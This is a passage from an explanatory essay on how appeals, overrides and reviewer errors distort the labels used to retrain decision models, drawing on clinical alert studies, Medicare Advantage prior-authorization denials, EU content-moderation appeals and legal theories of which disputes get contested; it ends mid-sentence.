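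Hospitals have much older evidence from drug alerts, most of which follow fixed rules. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies. In many of them, pharmacists or doctors checked overrides against guidelines and patients' charts. The share of overrides they judged appropriate ranged from 29 to 100 percent. For drug allergy alerts, it was at least 63 percent in every study that reported it, while for drug interaction alerts it ranged from 0 to 95 percent.

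The 29 percent comes from *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, a study of alerts about drugs and kidney function. Doctors overrode 3,221 of 4,120 alerts, and checkers found 85 of a sample of 289 overrides appropriate. As with the blood pressure alerts described earlier, an appropriate override doesn't necessarily mean the alert was wrong, because a plan to monitor the patient often counted as a good reason to override.

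Studies of newer AI systems mostly agree with the arithmetic. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* studied the diagnosis of Barrett's oesophagus, a condition that can lead to cancer. Examiners rejected correct AI advice and reached a wrong diagnosis in 16 percent of cases. They rejected incorrect advice and reached a correct diagnosis in about 5 percent. On these figures, no more than a quarter of the diagnoses that went against the AI were right.

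*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) tested a language model's advice in 16 Kenyan clinics. The system raised a red alert when a clinician's notes suggested a critical problem. A panel of family physicians reviewed 1,000 of these alerts and judged the advice in 918 to be definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and in 42 to be unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians disregarded the advice entirely in 232 cases. Even if they rejected all 42 pieces of bad advice, those would make up only 18 percent of the rejections. A rejection is therefore a weak basis for labelling the advice wrong, although the other rejections weren't necessarily mistakes, since a patient can have more than one reasonable treatment plan.

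How often a reviewer's rejections are right depends partly on how often the model is wrong. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study with mostly nurses, participants rejected 374 of 748 incorrect recommendations and 112 of 680 correct ones, so 77 percent of their rejections were right. The researchers had deliberately made just over half of the recommendations wrong. If the same people rejected wrong and right advice at the same rates while using a model with 95 percent accuracy, then out of 1,000 recommendations they would reject 25 of the 50 wrong ones and about 156 of the 950 correct ones, and only 14 percent of their rejections would be right.

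That projection is probably too pessimistic, because people who have seen a system fail half the time are likely to be more suspicious than users of a good one. Still, it illustrates why override accuracy measured on one system shouldn't be assumed to hold for another.

### Experts who disagree with each other

All these studies need someone to decide what the right answer was, often another expert. In *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making*, Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues (2023) examined how much the choice of expert matters. Eleven intensive-care consultants at a Glasgow hospital each rated the same 60 patient records on a five-point severity scale, using six measurements such as heart rate and blood pressure. Their agreement was only fair, with a kappa of 0.383, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.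 One consultant put 3 percent of the records in the middle category, while another put 37 percent there.

The researchers then trained a separate model on each consultant's ratings and ran all eleven on 2,600 records from another dataset. The models agreed with one another even less than the consultants had, with an average kappa of 0.255 between pairs. If each consultant had been the only reviewer at a different hospital, the eleven hospitals would have had noticeably different models.

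Checking overrides with a second expert has the same weakness. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), which evaluated a tool similar to the one in the Kenyan trial, physicians rated whether clinicians' notes contained errors. Agreement between two physicians was low (kappa = 0.260). An operator that asked one of them to check its overrides would get a different list of false labels than if it asked the other.

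### Random, concentrated and shared errors

Reviewers with the same accuracy can do very different amounts of harm, depending on where their errors fall.

Random errors are the least damaging, as long as the operator keeps the reviews that ended in agreement. Suppose a model leaves up 1,000 near-identical posts that break no rules, and a reviewer checks them all and wrongly removes 10 percent at random. Training on all 1,000 reviews gives the model 900 "keep" labels and 100 "remove" labels. It learns that such posts are probably fine and keeps them all, which makes it more accurate than the reviewer. If the operator trains only on the overrides, the model gets 100 false "remove" labels and no "keep" labels to balance them. The 900 agreements are useful because the reviewer looked at those posts, whereas nobody reviewed the posts that went uncontested.

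More data doesn't fix reviewer errors that are concentrated in one group. If reviewers misread posts in a certain dialect 60 percent of the time, training on more of their labels will make the model more confident in the wrong answer. In the running example, reviewers overturned 95 percent of the wrongful denials they saw. If they overturned only 60 percent of those from group B, its 15 appeals would yield 9 correction labels instead of 14, and the log would record the other 6 wrongful denials as upheld.

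Reviewers can also pick up a concentrated error from the model. In an experiment with 457 hospital clinicians, researchers built deliberately biased models, such as one that gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that seeing a biased model's output cut the clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, from about 73 percent. Showing them which parts of the X-ray the model had relied on didn't help.

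A reviewer may repeat an error in the first decision because they are following that decision, or because the case is hard to judge even without seeing it. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians who saw an incorrect AI diagnosis gave the same wrong diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations. Physicians who couldn't see the AI's diagnosis made the same mistake in 19 of 47. The study was too small to establish that seeing the AI's diagnosis made a difference, but it suggests that hiding the first decision from an appeal reviewer would leave many shared errors.

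The effects are larger when the first decision comes with convincing support. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) measured how often physicians who had the right answer kept it when a language model gave them a wrong one. They kept it 92 percent of the time when they judged that none of the model's cited sources supported its answer, but only 35 percent of the time when they thought a source did.

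The format of a model's answer also affects how often reviewers accept its errors. In the radiology experiment reported in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, physicians followed 80 percent of the model's wrong diagnoses when it gave a ranked list of possibilities with an incorrect explanation, and about 31 percent when it gave its standard output. Changing the interface could therefore change the override labels even if the model and reviewers stayed the same.

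An appeal reviewer may itself be an AI model, which costs little to run, doesn't get tired, and on some tasks agrees with people about as well as they agree with each other. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, the kappa between physicians and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on whether a note contained an error was 0.283, slightly higher than the 0.260 between two physicians.

The estimated reduction in treatment errors was also larger by the AI graders' ratings (19 to 22 percent) than by the physicians' (13 percent). This gap would be expected if the AI graders shared some of the tool's blind spots, but it doesn't establish a bias on its own, because random mistakes by the physicians would also have made the measured effect smaller than the real one.

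AI reviewers can also defer to an earlier ruling. *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) tested how a medical AI system responds when told that a physician disagrees with its diagnosis. A wrong answer was more persuasive when it came from someone senior. An operator that shows its AI reviewer the first moderator's decision and rank risks having the reviewer simply endorse that decision.

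### When most reviewers share a bias

Operators often deal with unreliable reviewers by pooling their answers. Keswani and colleagues prove that in one simple setting, training on pooled labels does nothing to remove a bias that most reviewers share.

Suppose there are ten reviewers. Eight are always right about group A but guess on group B, where they are right half the time. The other two are always right about group B and guess on group A. The system picks one reviewer at random for each case. Its expected accuracy is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 90 percent for group A and 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 60 percent for group B, a gap of 30 points.

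The system then tries to estimate how reliable each reviewer is. After each case, it treats the ruling as correct and gives more weight to reviewers who agreed with it and less to the others. Reviewers with more weight get more of the later cases. But since only one reviewer decided the case, that reviewer always agrees with the ruling and gains weight even if the ruling was wrong.

On a case from group B, the system has a 20 percent chance of picking a reviewer who is good at such cases. Giving that reviewer extra weight raises the system's accuracy on group B by, say, 0.4 units. The system has an 80 percent chance of picking a guesser, and the extra weight then lowers accuracy by 0.1 units. The expected change is 0.2 × 0.4 − 0.8 × 0.1 = 0. The expected change is also zero for group A, so on average the gap stays at 30 points.

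This is an average over many possible runs. In a single run, reviewers who gain weight early get more cases and so tend to gain more weight. The gap can therefore shrink or grow by chance, but the system has no tendency to correct itself.

The proof assumes that each case has one reviewer and that biased reviewers guess, so they are right 50 percent of the time. A majority vote would improve accuracy only if a randomly picked reviewer were right more than half the time, and below half it would reduce accuracy. Suppose the eight biased reviewers were right about group B only 30 percent of the time. A reviewer picked at random would then be right 44 percent of the time, and the majority of five independent picks would be right only 39 percent of the time.

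### Correcting for known error rates

If an operator knows how often its reviewers make each kind of mistake, it can adjust the training to compensate. Suppose reviewers uphold a share e₁ of wrongful denials and overturn a share e₀ of rightful ones. If a share p of some type of denial is wrongful, reviewers will overturn

q = (1 − e₁)p + e₀(1 − p),

which rearranges to

p = (q − e₀) / (1 − e₀ − e₁).

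For instance, if e₁ = 0.20 and e₀ = 0.05 and reviewers overturn 27.5 percent of a random batch of denials, then p = 0.225 / 0.75 = 0.30, the true rate in the running example.

Loss correction builds the same idea into training. The loss is the penalty for a wrong prediction. Write L₁ for the penalty the model would incur on a case if the denial were wrongful, and L₀ for the penalty if it were rightful. The operator replaces the usual penalties with these:

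- for a denial that reviewers overturned, [(1 − e₀)L₁ − e₁L₀] / (1 − e₀ − e₁);
- for a denial that reviewers upheld, [(1 − e₁)L₀ − e₀L₁] / (1 − e₀ − e₁).

When a denial really was wrongful, the first penalty applies with probability 1 − e₁ and the second with probability e₁. The L₀ terms cancel in the average, which is exactly L₁. The same holds for rightful denials, so given enough data, the model learns what it would have learned from correct labels.

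The method needs e₀ and e₁ in advance, estimated from cases where the operator knows the right answer from a source other than the review. It also needs reviews in which the reviewer agreed with the model. If the operator keeps only overturned denials, every label is "wrongful", so among those cases e₀ = 1 and e₁ = 0. The denominator is then zero, and the data contain no information for correcting the labels.

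Correcting every group's overturn rate with the same average error rate can widen a false gap between groups. Suppose 30 percent of denials are wrongful in both group A and group B, and reviewers overturn 5 percent of correct denials in each (e₀ = 0.05). But they miss 10 percent of wrongful denials in A and 50 percent in B, so they overturn 30.5 percent of A's denials and 18.5 percent of B's. If the operator corrects both figures with the average e₁ of 0.30, it will estimate that 39 percent of A's denials and 21 percent of B's were wrongful, which widens the gap from 12 points to about 18.

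### Estimating each reviewer's reliability

When several people review the same cases, the operator can estimate their error rates without knowing any right answers. The standard approach, which the statisticians Dawid and Skene published in 1979, starts by treating the majority answer in each case as provisionally correct. It scores each reviewer against those answers, recalculates the answers with more weight on reviewers who scored well, and repeats both steps until the results barely change.

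The weights follow from the odds that each reviewer is right. In this example, "keep" and "remove" are equally likely to be right beforehand. If two reviewers with 80 percent accuracy say "keep" and one with 95 percent accuracy says "remove", the odds are 4 × 4 = 16 for "keep" against 19 for "remove", so "remove" is slightly more likely to be right.

This approach needs several reviewers to judge the same case, but most overrides come from a single clinician who was treating the patient. It also assumes that reviewers err independently and that the initial majority answers are mostly right. If eight out of ten reviewers consistently make the same mistake, the method will rate those eight as reliable and the two who are correct as error-prone.

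Sylolypavan and colleagues measured reliability differently, by testing whether a model trained on a consultant's ratings could reproduce them. A low score suggests that the consultant applied no consistent rule. The team trained one model on the majority vote of all eleven consultants and another on the majority vote of only the most consistent. On records from patients who were about to leave intensive care alive or die there, the model trained on all eleven scored 0.254 out of 1 and the other scored 0.438.

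That is a large improvement from a check that takes little effort, but neither score is good, and 60 records is very little training data. Consistency also doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a reviewer who upheld every denial without reading it would get a perfect consistency score. Two of the most consistent consultants produced models that had a kappa of only 0.27 with each other, so at least one of them was consistently applying a poor rule.

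### Matching reviewers to cases

Keswani and colleagues propose sending each case to the reviewers most likely to judge it well. The operator scores how well each reviewer fits each type of case, and the system uses these scores as its initial weights. In the ten-reviewer example, if reviewers who guess on a group get a quarter of the weight of those who don't, accuracy starts at 97 percent for group A and 75 percent for group B. The gap falls from 30 points to 22, and it would disappear if the guessers got no weight. Reviewers who gain weight early tend to keep gaining it, and good initial scores also make this tendency favour those who judge well.

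In one test, two simulated reviewers were each always right on one type of case and right 20 percent of the time on another. With fairly weak starting scores, the system reached 92 percent accuracy in one run, compared with about 60 percent when it had no information about which reviewer was good at which type of case.

A more realistic test used 25,000 Twitter posts and 40 simulated reviewers, 30 of whom were better at judging standard English and 10 at judging African-American English. Identifying two suitable reviewers for each dialect raised overall accuracy from 79 percent to 82 or 83 percent. This gain is modest, given that results varied by 3 to 6 points between runs. Nobody has yet reported a test of the method with real reviewers.

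The operator must know something about its reviewers before it starts. Keswani and colleagues suggest using background, such as whether a moderator writes in the dialect of the post. This is plausible for language, but the bail judges show that people with similar backgrounds can differ greatly in skill. Keswani and colleagues also suggest labeling a small set of posts by hand, having every reviewer judge them, and sending each new post to reviewers who did well on similar ones. This is safer, but the operator then has to make sure that the people who label the test set don't share the reviewers' blind spots.

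## Training only on contested cases

Even a reviewer who never made a mistake could rule only on the cases they received. The simplest way for an operator to handle the rest is to discard them and train the next version only on decisions that somebody overrode, appealed or disputed. That would be harmless if contested cases were a fair sample of all decisions, but they rarely are, because people decide whether to contest a decision partly by considering whether it was wrong.

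### What the model learns

In the running example, 120 people in group A and 15 in group B appeal, and reviewers overturn 95 percent of the denials they see. A model trained on these 135 cases learns that 95 percent of denials are wrong in both groups, when the true figure is 30 percent. Group A also supplies eight of every nine training cases, so the model learns what a wrongful denial looks like mostly from group A.

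Reviewers uphold about 7 of the 135 denials. Since nobody in the example appeals a rightful denial, all 7 are reviewer errors, and the training data contains no correct denials.

As with the knee scans, the new model's best yes-or-no answer is to approve everything. On the 2,000 requests in the example, that would replace 600 wrongful denials with 1,400 wrongful approvals. Appeals held back for testing would be skewed the same way, so the model would score about 95 percent on them, although it would be right on only 30 percent of all the denials.

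This is the selective labels problem described earlier for blocked card payments. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) express it in probabilities in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*. X is a case's features, Y = 1 means the answer is "yes", and D = 1 means somebody's decision caused the answer to become known. The operator wants P(Y = 1 | X), but a model trained on the labelled cases estimates P(Y = 1 | X, D = 1). In their setting, D depends on which calls the staff at a child-abuse hotline choose to investigate. With appeals, it depends on whether the person whose request the model denied chooses to appeal.

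De-Arteaga and colleagues used 83,311 reports to the hotline in Allegheny County to test how much training only on investigated calls harms a model. In one test, they altered the data so that staff were always right about the calls they confidently dismissed. A model trained only on investigated calls then gave many of the dismissed calls risk scores that were too high, and this error couldn't be detected from its results on investigated calls. In the unaltered data, the same kind of model gave dismissed calls fairly low scores. Selective labels can therefore be almost harmless, but the labelled cases alone aren't enough to tell whether they are.

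For appeals, the size of the distortion depends on one ratio. Let k be the contest rate for wrong decisions divided by the contest rate for right ones. Then

odds of being wrong among contested cases = k × odds of being wrong among all cases.

With 30 percent of denials wrongful, the odds are 3 to 7, which gives:

| k | Share of contested denials that are wrongful |
|---|---|
| 1 | 30% |
| 2 | 46% |
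| 5 | 68% |
| 20 | 90% |

The running example is the extreme case, in which k is infinite. To calculate k, an operator needs a random audit as well as its appeal counts, because it has to know how many uncontested decisions were wrong.

### Nursing-facility admissions in Medicare Advantage

Medicare Advantage plans are private insurance plans that the US government pays to cover people on Medicare, most of whom are over 65. The plans often require prior authorization, meaning the insurer must approve care in advance. In *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) examined how 19 insurers handled requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities, which provide short-term nursing and therapy after a hospital stay. The insurers denied 12 percent of requests in June 2024. Patients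 and their providers appealed 18 percent of the denials, and the insurers overturned 95 percent of the appealed denials.

Awesome Capital's *Private Medicare Denies Long-Term and Rehab Care at Exceedingly High Rates* (2026), a repost of a news story, quotes the counts from the full report. The insurers denied about 13,500 requests, received 2,445 appeals and overturned 2,313 denials. Suppose that every overturned denial was wrong and every upheld one was right. Then:

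- If every unappealed denial was right, 2,313 of the 13,500 were wrong, or about 17 percent.
- If every unappealed denial was wrong, only the 132 upheld denials were right, and about 99 percent were wrong.

If people appeal a share a of denials and reviewers overturn a share o of those appealed, the share of all denials that were wrong lies between a × o and 1 − a × (1 − o). More data of the same kind won't narrow this range, because its width is 1 − a, the share of denials that nobody appealed. If unappealed denials are wrong no more often than appealed ones, the upper limit drops to o, which isn't much help when o is 95 percent.

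The inspector general concluded that some patients were denied necessary care and that the unappealed denials were a cause for concern. Both conclusions are reasonable even if the 95 percent figure does not hold for all denials, but a model trained only on the appeals would depend on it holding for all of them.

The 17 percent isn't a firm lower limit either, because insurers can overturn a denial for other reasons. When an insurer upholds a denial, the case can go to an independent reviewer, and a ruling against the insurer hurts its star rating, a public measure of plan quality. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026), from the health policy research organisation KFF, suggests that insurers may prefer to overturn denials before they reach that reviewer. UnitedHealth received 42 percent of the appeals and overturned the denial in 99.7 percent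 of them. That is roughly 1,024 reversals and 3 upheld denials, so a model trained on UnitedHealth's appeals would have almost no examples of a correct denial.

The inspector general also studied two more expensive kinds of care. The table combines those figures with the average 2023 payment per stay in traditional Medicare, the government-run programme.

| | Average payment | Denials appealed | Appeals overturned | Possible wrongful share of denials |
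|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled nursing facility | $16,000 | 18% | 95% | 17–99% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | $24,000 | 31% | 43% | 13–82% |
| Long-term care hospital | $43,000 | 36% | 36% | 13–77% |

The appeals don't establish which kind of denial is most often wrong. Nursing-facility denials have by far the highest figure in the "overturned" column, but the ranges in the last column overlap almost completely. Overturn rates also varied by company. For long-term care hospitals, CVS Health overturned 10 percent of appealed denials and Elevance Health overturned 69 percent.

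For HHS OIG's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns*, experts examined a random sample of 250 prior authorization denials that 15 large insurers issued in one week of June 2019. They estimated that 13 percent of denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules. Insurers overturned more than 80 percent of appealed denials that year, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). A model trained on the appeals would have learned an error rate about six times the random-sample estimate.

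These figures also allow an estimate of the error rate among denials that nobody appealed. Patients appealed 7.5 percent of denials in 2019, and successful appeals amounted to about 6 percent of all denials. If every overturned denial was wrong, another 7 percent of all denials were wrong but unappealed, which is about 8 percent of the unappealed ones. The estimate is rough because the sample was small and its reviewers applied Medicare's rules to the original files, whereas an appeal can succeed because of a new document.

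### Appeals in the European Union

Content moderation produces far more appeals but less information about the decisions they are drawn from. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports the figures mentioned earlier, 165 million contested decisions with 30 percent reversed. It doesn't give the total number of decisions that users could have contested, so the appeal rate can't be calculated from it. If users contested one decision in 100, the wrongful share could be anywhere from 0.3 to 99.3 percent, depending on how many of the uncontested decisions were wrong.

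Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* compiles the very large platforms' own reports for the second half of 2025. Platforms that disclosed outcomes reversed their decisions, at least in part, in 39.1 percent of 45.3 million complaints. The rate was 9.6 percent for YouTube, 46.2 percent for TikTok and 93.5 percent for the online shop SHEIN. Maynard calls the reversal rate the closest thing to a "self-graded error rate" that the law provides. That may be true, but it is a poor substitute for an actual error rate, because YouTube's lower figure could mean either that its moderation is more accurate than TikTok's or that it receives more hopeless complaints.

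Platforms can also influence who complains. EU law lets them suspend people who repeatedly file unfounded complaints, and YouTube imposed about 1.5 million such suspensions in those six months. If the threat of suspension deters people with weak cases, the remaining complaints will succeed more often, even if moderation hasn't changed. The threat could also deter people with good cases, and the platform would then lose valuable labels.

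Few users take their complaints to an out-of-court dispute body. The platforms reported 14,989 such disputes in the same six months, about one for every 3,000 internal complaints they had decided. The dispute bodies ruled against the platform in 85.5 percent of completed cases. Default rulings like those described earlier probably inflate this figure, but users who go that far may also have unusually strong cases.

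### Two theories of who contests

Legal scholars have studied this problem for decades because they too see only the disputes that reach a court. In *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, Priest and Klein (1984) argued that these disputes are not a random sample, and that under certain conditions they cluster around the point where either side could win.

Klerman and Lee, in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*, explain the model behind this argument. Each case is a point on a line, and the legal standard is another point. The plaintiff wins if the case falls on or to the right of the standard. Neither side knows exactly where the case lies, so each makes an estimate with some random error. The case goes to trial only if

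P_p − P_d > (C − S) / J,

where P_p and P_d are the plaintiff's and the defendant's estimates of the plaintiff's chance of winning, C is the total cost of a trial, S is the total cost of settling, and J is the sum at stake. In other words, the two sides must disagree by enough to make a trial worth its extra cost.

The two sides are more likely to disagree widely about the plaintiff's chance of winning when a case is close. Suppose the defendant's estimate of the case's strength is one standard deviation below the plaintiff's. If the plaintiff places the case exactly at the decision standard, the plaintiff sees a 50 percent chance of winning and the defendant sees 16 percent, a gap of 34 points. If the plaintiff places it two standard deviations below the decision standard, the chances are 2.2 and 0.1 percent, a gap of about 2 points. When a trial's extra cost is 20 percent of the sum at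 stake, the first case goes to trial and the second settles. As both sides' estimates become more accurate, only cases very near the decision standard go to trial, and plaintiffs win about half of them, however many of the original claims were valid.

The 50 percent result holds only if both sides have the same amount at stake, have similarly good information, and settle whenever a settlement would benefit both. A training set built from such disputes would contain roughly equal numbers of upheld and overturned decisions, nearly all of them close. It would leave out blatant errors, because the company would have conceded those cases, and clearly correct decisions, because the other side would have dropped them.

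Shavell (1995), in *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*, argues that giving the losing side the right to appeal lets society use that side's information about mistakes at low cost, since the higher court hears only some of the cases. Chopard, Marion and Roussey (2014), in *Does the Appeals Process Lower the Occurrence of Legal Errors?*, identify the two main assumptions behind this argument, which are that litigants know whether the trial court made an error and that appeal courts are more accurate than trial courts. Under these assumptions, people who lose correctly decided cases don't appeal. A training set of appealed cases would therefore consist almost entirely of wrong decisions, including blatant ones, as in the running example.

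Shavell also assumes that appeal judges infer nothing from the fact that someone appealed. If they reasoned that only victims of error appeal, and so reversed every decision, everyone who lost would have a reason to appeal, and an appeal would no longer suggest an error. UnitedHealth's 99.7 percent overturn rate is close to automatic reversal. Once patients and nursing facilities learn about it, more people who were correctly denied may appeal and win, which would make the labels less accurate.

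| | Priest and Klein | Shavell (1995) |
|---|---|---|
| Who contests | Parties who disagree about a close case | People who know the decision was wrong |
| Share overturned | About half | Nearly all |
| What the training set lacks | Clear cases of both kinds | Correct decisions |

### How well the theories fit

Klerman and Lee find strong evidence that litigated cases differ from settled ones, but only modest support for the 50 percent prediction. They also describe two studies in which the selection went in opposite directions. In modern medical malpractice, 10 percent of claims involving a real medical error went to trial, compared with 23 percent of claims without one, so weak claims were overrepresented at trial. In thirteenth-century private criminal prosecutions, juries found 82 percent of defendants guilty in litigated cases, compared with 37 percent in cases that the parties had tried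 to settle. A third study, of contingency-fee lawsuits in New York City, found little or no selection. An operator therefore can't assume that contested decisions are wrong more often than others, or by how much.

The simplest version of Shavell's theory doesn't fit the courts, since about three quarters of appeals in the United States fail. *On the Design of the Appeals Process* (Shavell, 2010), which gives that figure, also has a more realistic model in which appellants know only their probability of success. In one of its examples, an appeal costs society $100,000 and a reversal is worth $250,000, so a direct appeal is worthwhile only if the chance of success exceeds 40 percent. Appellants make a similar calculation with their own costs and benefits. For someone who values the effort of an appeal at $200, appealing the denial of a $16,000 nursing stay is worthwhile if the chance of winning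 is above 1.25 percent, while for a $300 piece of equipment the chance would have to be above 67 percent.

On this account, higher stakes should bring more appeals and a lower success rate. The three kinds of care in the Medicare Advantage table fit this pattern, and traditional Medicare fits it in part. In 2022, patients and suppliers appealed 1.5 percent of denials for medical equipment and won 63.9 percent of those appeals, while for ambulance transport they appealed 19.6 percent and won 26.3 percent. But appeals over hospital outpatient services were also fairly rare, at 6.6 percent of denials, and only 22.2 percent succeeded. In Medicare Advantage, the share of denials appealed rose from 7.5 percent in 2019 to 11.5 percent in 2024, yet the success rate stayed above 80 percent. Stakes and effort seem to matter, but they aren't the whole explanation.

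Shavell's later model probably suits first appeals against automated decisions better than Priest and Klein's does, because there is usually no bargaining before the appeal. A user whose post is removed can't negotiate with the platform, and appealing takes a few minutes at most. People with weak cases appeal too, which may be why platforms reverse only 30 to 40 percent of contested decisions. Priest and Klein's model better fits disputes that either side can concede before the ruling, such as card chargebacks. It may also fit the independent review of insurance denials, if insurers concede the cases they expect to lose. An insurer's internal appeals could then be mostly reversals, while the cases that reach the independent reviewer are mostly close, so the two sets of labels shouldn't be pooled without care.

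### Language, help and money

Both theories leave out people who know a decision was wrong and still do nothing. Language is one possible reason. Appeals Centre Europe accepts disputes about posts in most EU languages, but users have to fill in the form in one of seven. The form isn't available in Lithuanian or Slovak, yet Lithuania and Slovakia are among the five countries with the most eligible disputes per person. Germany, the EU's most populous country, is only fifth in absolute numbers.

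Organised help can quickly increase the number of disputes. The centre received nine times as many eligible disputes in March 2026 as in April 2025. Part of the rise came from the centre accepting new kinds of dispute, but it attributes the March peak to "strong engagement from user groups". A model trained on that month's disputes would learn disproportionately from the posts those groups cared about.

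In Medicare Advantage, much of the help with appeals comes from doctors and care facilities, which can appeal for a patient and often have a financial interest in winning. A trade association for nursing facilities responded to the inspector general's findings by urging more patients to fight denials. Differences in professional help may also explain some of the variation in appeal rates between insurers. Patients and providers appealed 19.9 percent of CVS Health's denials in 2024 but 1.6 percent of Kaiser's. Kaiser generally runs its own hospitals and works with an affiliated medical group, so the doctors who might appeal have close ties to the insurer. They may also settle disagreements before anyone files a formal request.

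Patients who would benefit most from an appeal may be the least able to make one. Insurers denied 40 percent of requests for skilled nursing care from nursing home residents, compared with 11 percent from everyone else. If those residents are also less likely to appeal, a model trained only on appeals will learn least about the group with the highest denial rate.

Income could have a similar effect, since an appeal takes time and may require paid advice. The figures that insurers report to Medicare can't be used to test this because they are totals for each insurance contract, with no information about individual patients. In Hübert's (2019) theoretical model, even unbiased judges come to favour litigants with more resources if the judges dislike being reversed and those litigants are more likely to appeal. A machine-learning model could develop the same slant for a different reason, if most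 of its corrections come from people who can afford to appeal.

### When contested cases are worth having

Contested cases can still be better training material than random ones. Suppose an insurer scores each patient's need for rehabilitation from 0 to 100, and its reviewers approve anyone above a certain line. The model has learned only roughly where the line is. If scores are spread evenly, a random sample of 1,000 cases contains about 100 within 5 points of the line. The other 900 add little, because the model already gets them right. If people contest only close decisions, as in Priest and Klein's model, 100 contested cases provide about as much information about the line as the 1,000 random ones, with a tenth of the reviewing work.

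Training on contested cases alone works only if the labels include both outcomes. A hundred approvals and no denials would show that the approval threshold is below some of the scores, but not where it is. The nursing-facility appeals are lopsided in this way, with 2,313 reversals and 132 upheld denials. Reviewers are also more likely to make mistakes and disagree on close cases, so the operator may need several rulings on each, which reduces the saving.

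Blatant errors are useful because they can reveal a kind of case that the model consistently gets wrong, such as the Colombian police cartoon that Meta's systems kept removing. A few successful appeals are enough to identify the problem, and the operator can then look for similar posts that nobody appealed.

Because of this distortion, an operator can't use the contested cases directly to estimate how many of its denials are wrong. It may still be able to use them to rank denials, so that staff can recheck the most doubtful first, provided k is the same for every kind of case. All the odds are then too high by the same factor, so the order doesn't change.

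In a hypothetical example, an insurer denies 1,000 scans, 100 of them wrongly, and 1,000 ambulance rides, 500 of them wrongly. If people appeal 36 percent of wrongful denials and 6 percent of rightful ones for both services, k is 6 for both. Now suppose that scan patients appeal only 2 percent of rightful denials, while a billing company appeals 40 percent of all ambulance denials without checking their merits. Then k is 18 for scans and 1 for ambulance rides. With accurate reviewers, the contested cases would give these results:

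| Share of denials that are wrongful | Scans | Ambulance rides |
|---|---|---|
| Among all denials | 10% | 50% |
| Among appeals, same k | 40% | 86% |
| Among appeals, different k | 67% | 50% |

All the labels are accurate in both versions. With the same k, both figures are too high but in the right order. With different values of k, the model ranks scan denials as more doubtful, and staff would spend their time rechecking the wrong service.

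The operator can limit the damage by adding contested cases to a representative training set instead of replacing it. Suppose the operator has correct labels for 10,000 randomly chosen denials, 30 percent of them wrongful, and adds the 135 appeals from the running example. The share labelled wrongful rises only to 30.9 percent. But if the operator counts each appeal 50 times to increase its influence on the model, the share rises to 56 percent.

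## Counting uncontested decisions as correct

An operator that wants to keep its uncontested cases can count them as correct. It labels a decision wrong if a reviewer overturned it and correct otherwise, which gives the model plenty of examples of both kinds. In the running example, training on appeals alone left 135 cases, none of them a correct denial. Counting uncontested decisions as correct keeps all 2,000 cases, with about 128 labelled wrong and 1,872 labelled correct. Of those 1,872 labels, 1,400 are true. The other 472 are on wrongful denials that nobody appealed or that reviewers upheld by mistake.

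### What the model learns

A wrongful denial gets the label "wrong" only if somebody contests it and a reviewer then overturns it. A rightful denial can also get that label, if somebody contests it and the reviewer makes a mistake or the operator loses by default. For any kind of denial, the share labelled wrong is therefore

q = p × c₁ × o₁ + (1 − p) × c₀ × o₀,

where p is the share that really are wrongful, c₁ and c₀ are the contest rates for wrongful and rightful denials, and o₁ and o₀ are the shares of those contests that end in a reversal. The operator wants the model to learn p, but with enough data it learns q.

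In the running example, nobody appeals a correct denial, so the second term is zero and q is again 11.4 percent for group A and 1.4 percent for group B. The model learns that its denials are eight times more reliable for group B, although it wrongly denies people in both groups equally often.

This gap is large enough to hide big differences in the true error rate:

| | Denials that are wrongful | Wrongful denials appealed | Learned error rate |
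|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 30% | 40% | 11.4% |
| Group B | 30% | 5% | 1.4% |
| Group B, twice as many errors | 60% | 5% | 2.9% |
| Group B, every denial wrongful | 100% | 5% | 4.8% |

If the model's true error rate for group B doubled, it would still rank group B's denials as four times safer than group A's. Group B would rank as less safe only if its true error rate were more than eight times group A's, which is impossible if more than 12.5 percent of group A's denials are wrongful.

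The second term can also distort the ranking. Suppose a billing company appeals every denial it receives and wins a fifth of the appeals by default, even though every denial was correct. The learned error rate for its cases is 20 percent, higher than for either group, although the true rate is zero.

A postcode or the language of a form may be enough for the model to distinguish the groups, even without group labels. If nothing in its inputs separates them, it learns 6.4 percent for everyone, which is much too low but doesn't favour either group.

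The effect depends on how the operator uses the learned rates. A model that gives the likelier answer will go on denying all 2,000 requests despite the successful appeals, since no group's rate is anywhere near 50 percent. Even for a kind of request that should always be approved, people would have to appeal more than 53 percent of the denials before the model changed its answer, if reviewers overturn 95 percent of the wrongful denials that are appealed. A test on held-out cases from the same log wouldn't reveal the problem, because a model that denies everything agrees with 93.6 percent of the labels, even though only 70 percent of its decisions are right.

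The operator could instead have staff recheck every denial with a learned error rate above, say, 5 percent. Staff would then recheck all of group A's denials and none of group B's, even if every denial in group B were wrongful, as the last row of the table shows.

As with training on appeals alone, the ranking survives if people and reviewers behave the same way for every kind of case. The formula can be rearranged as

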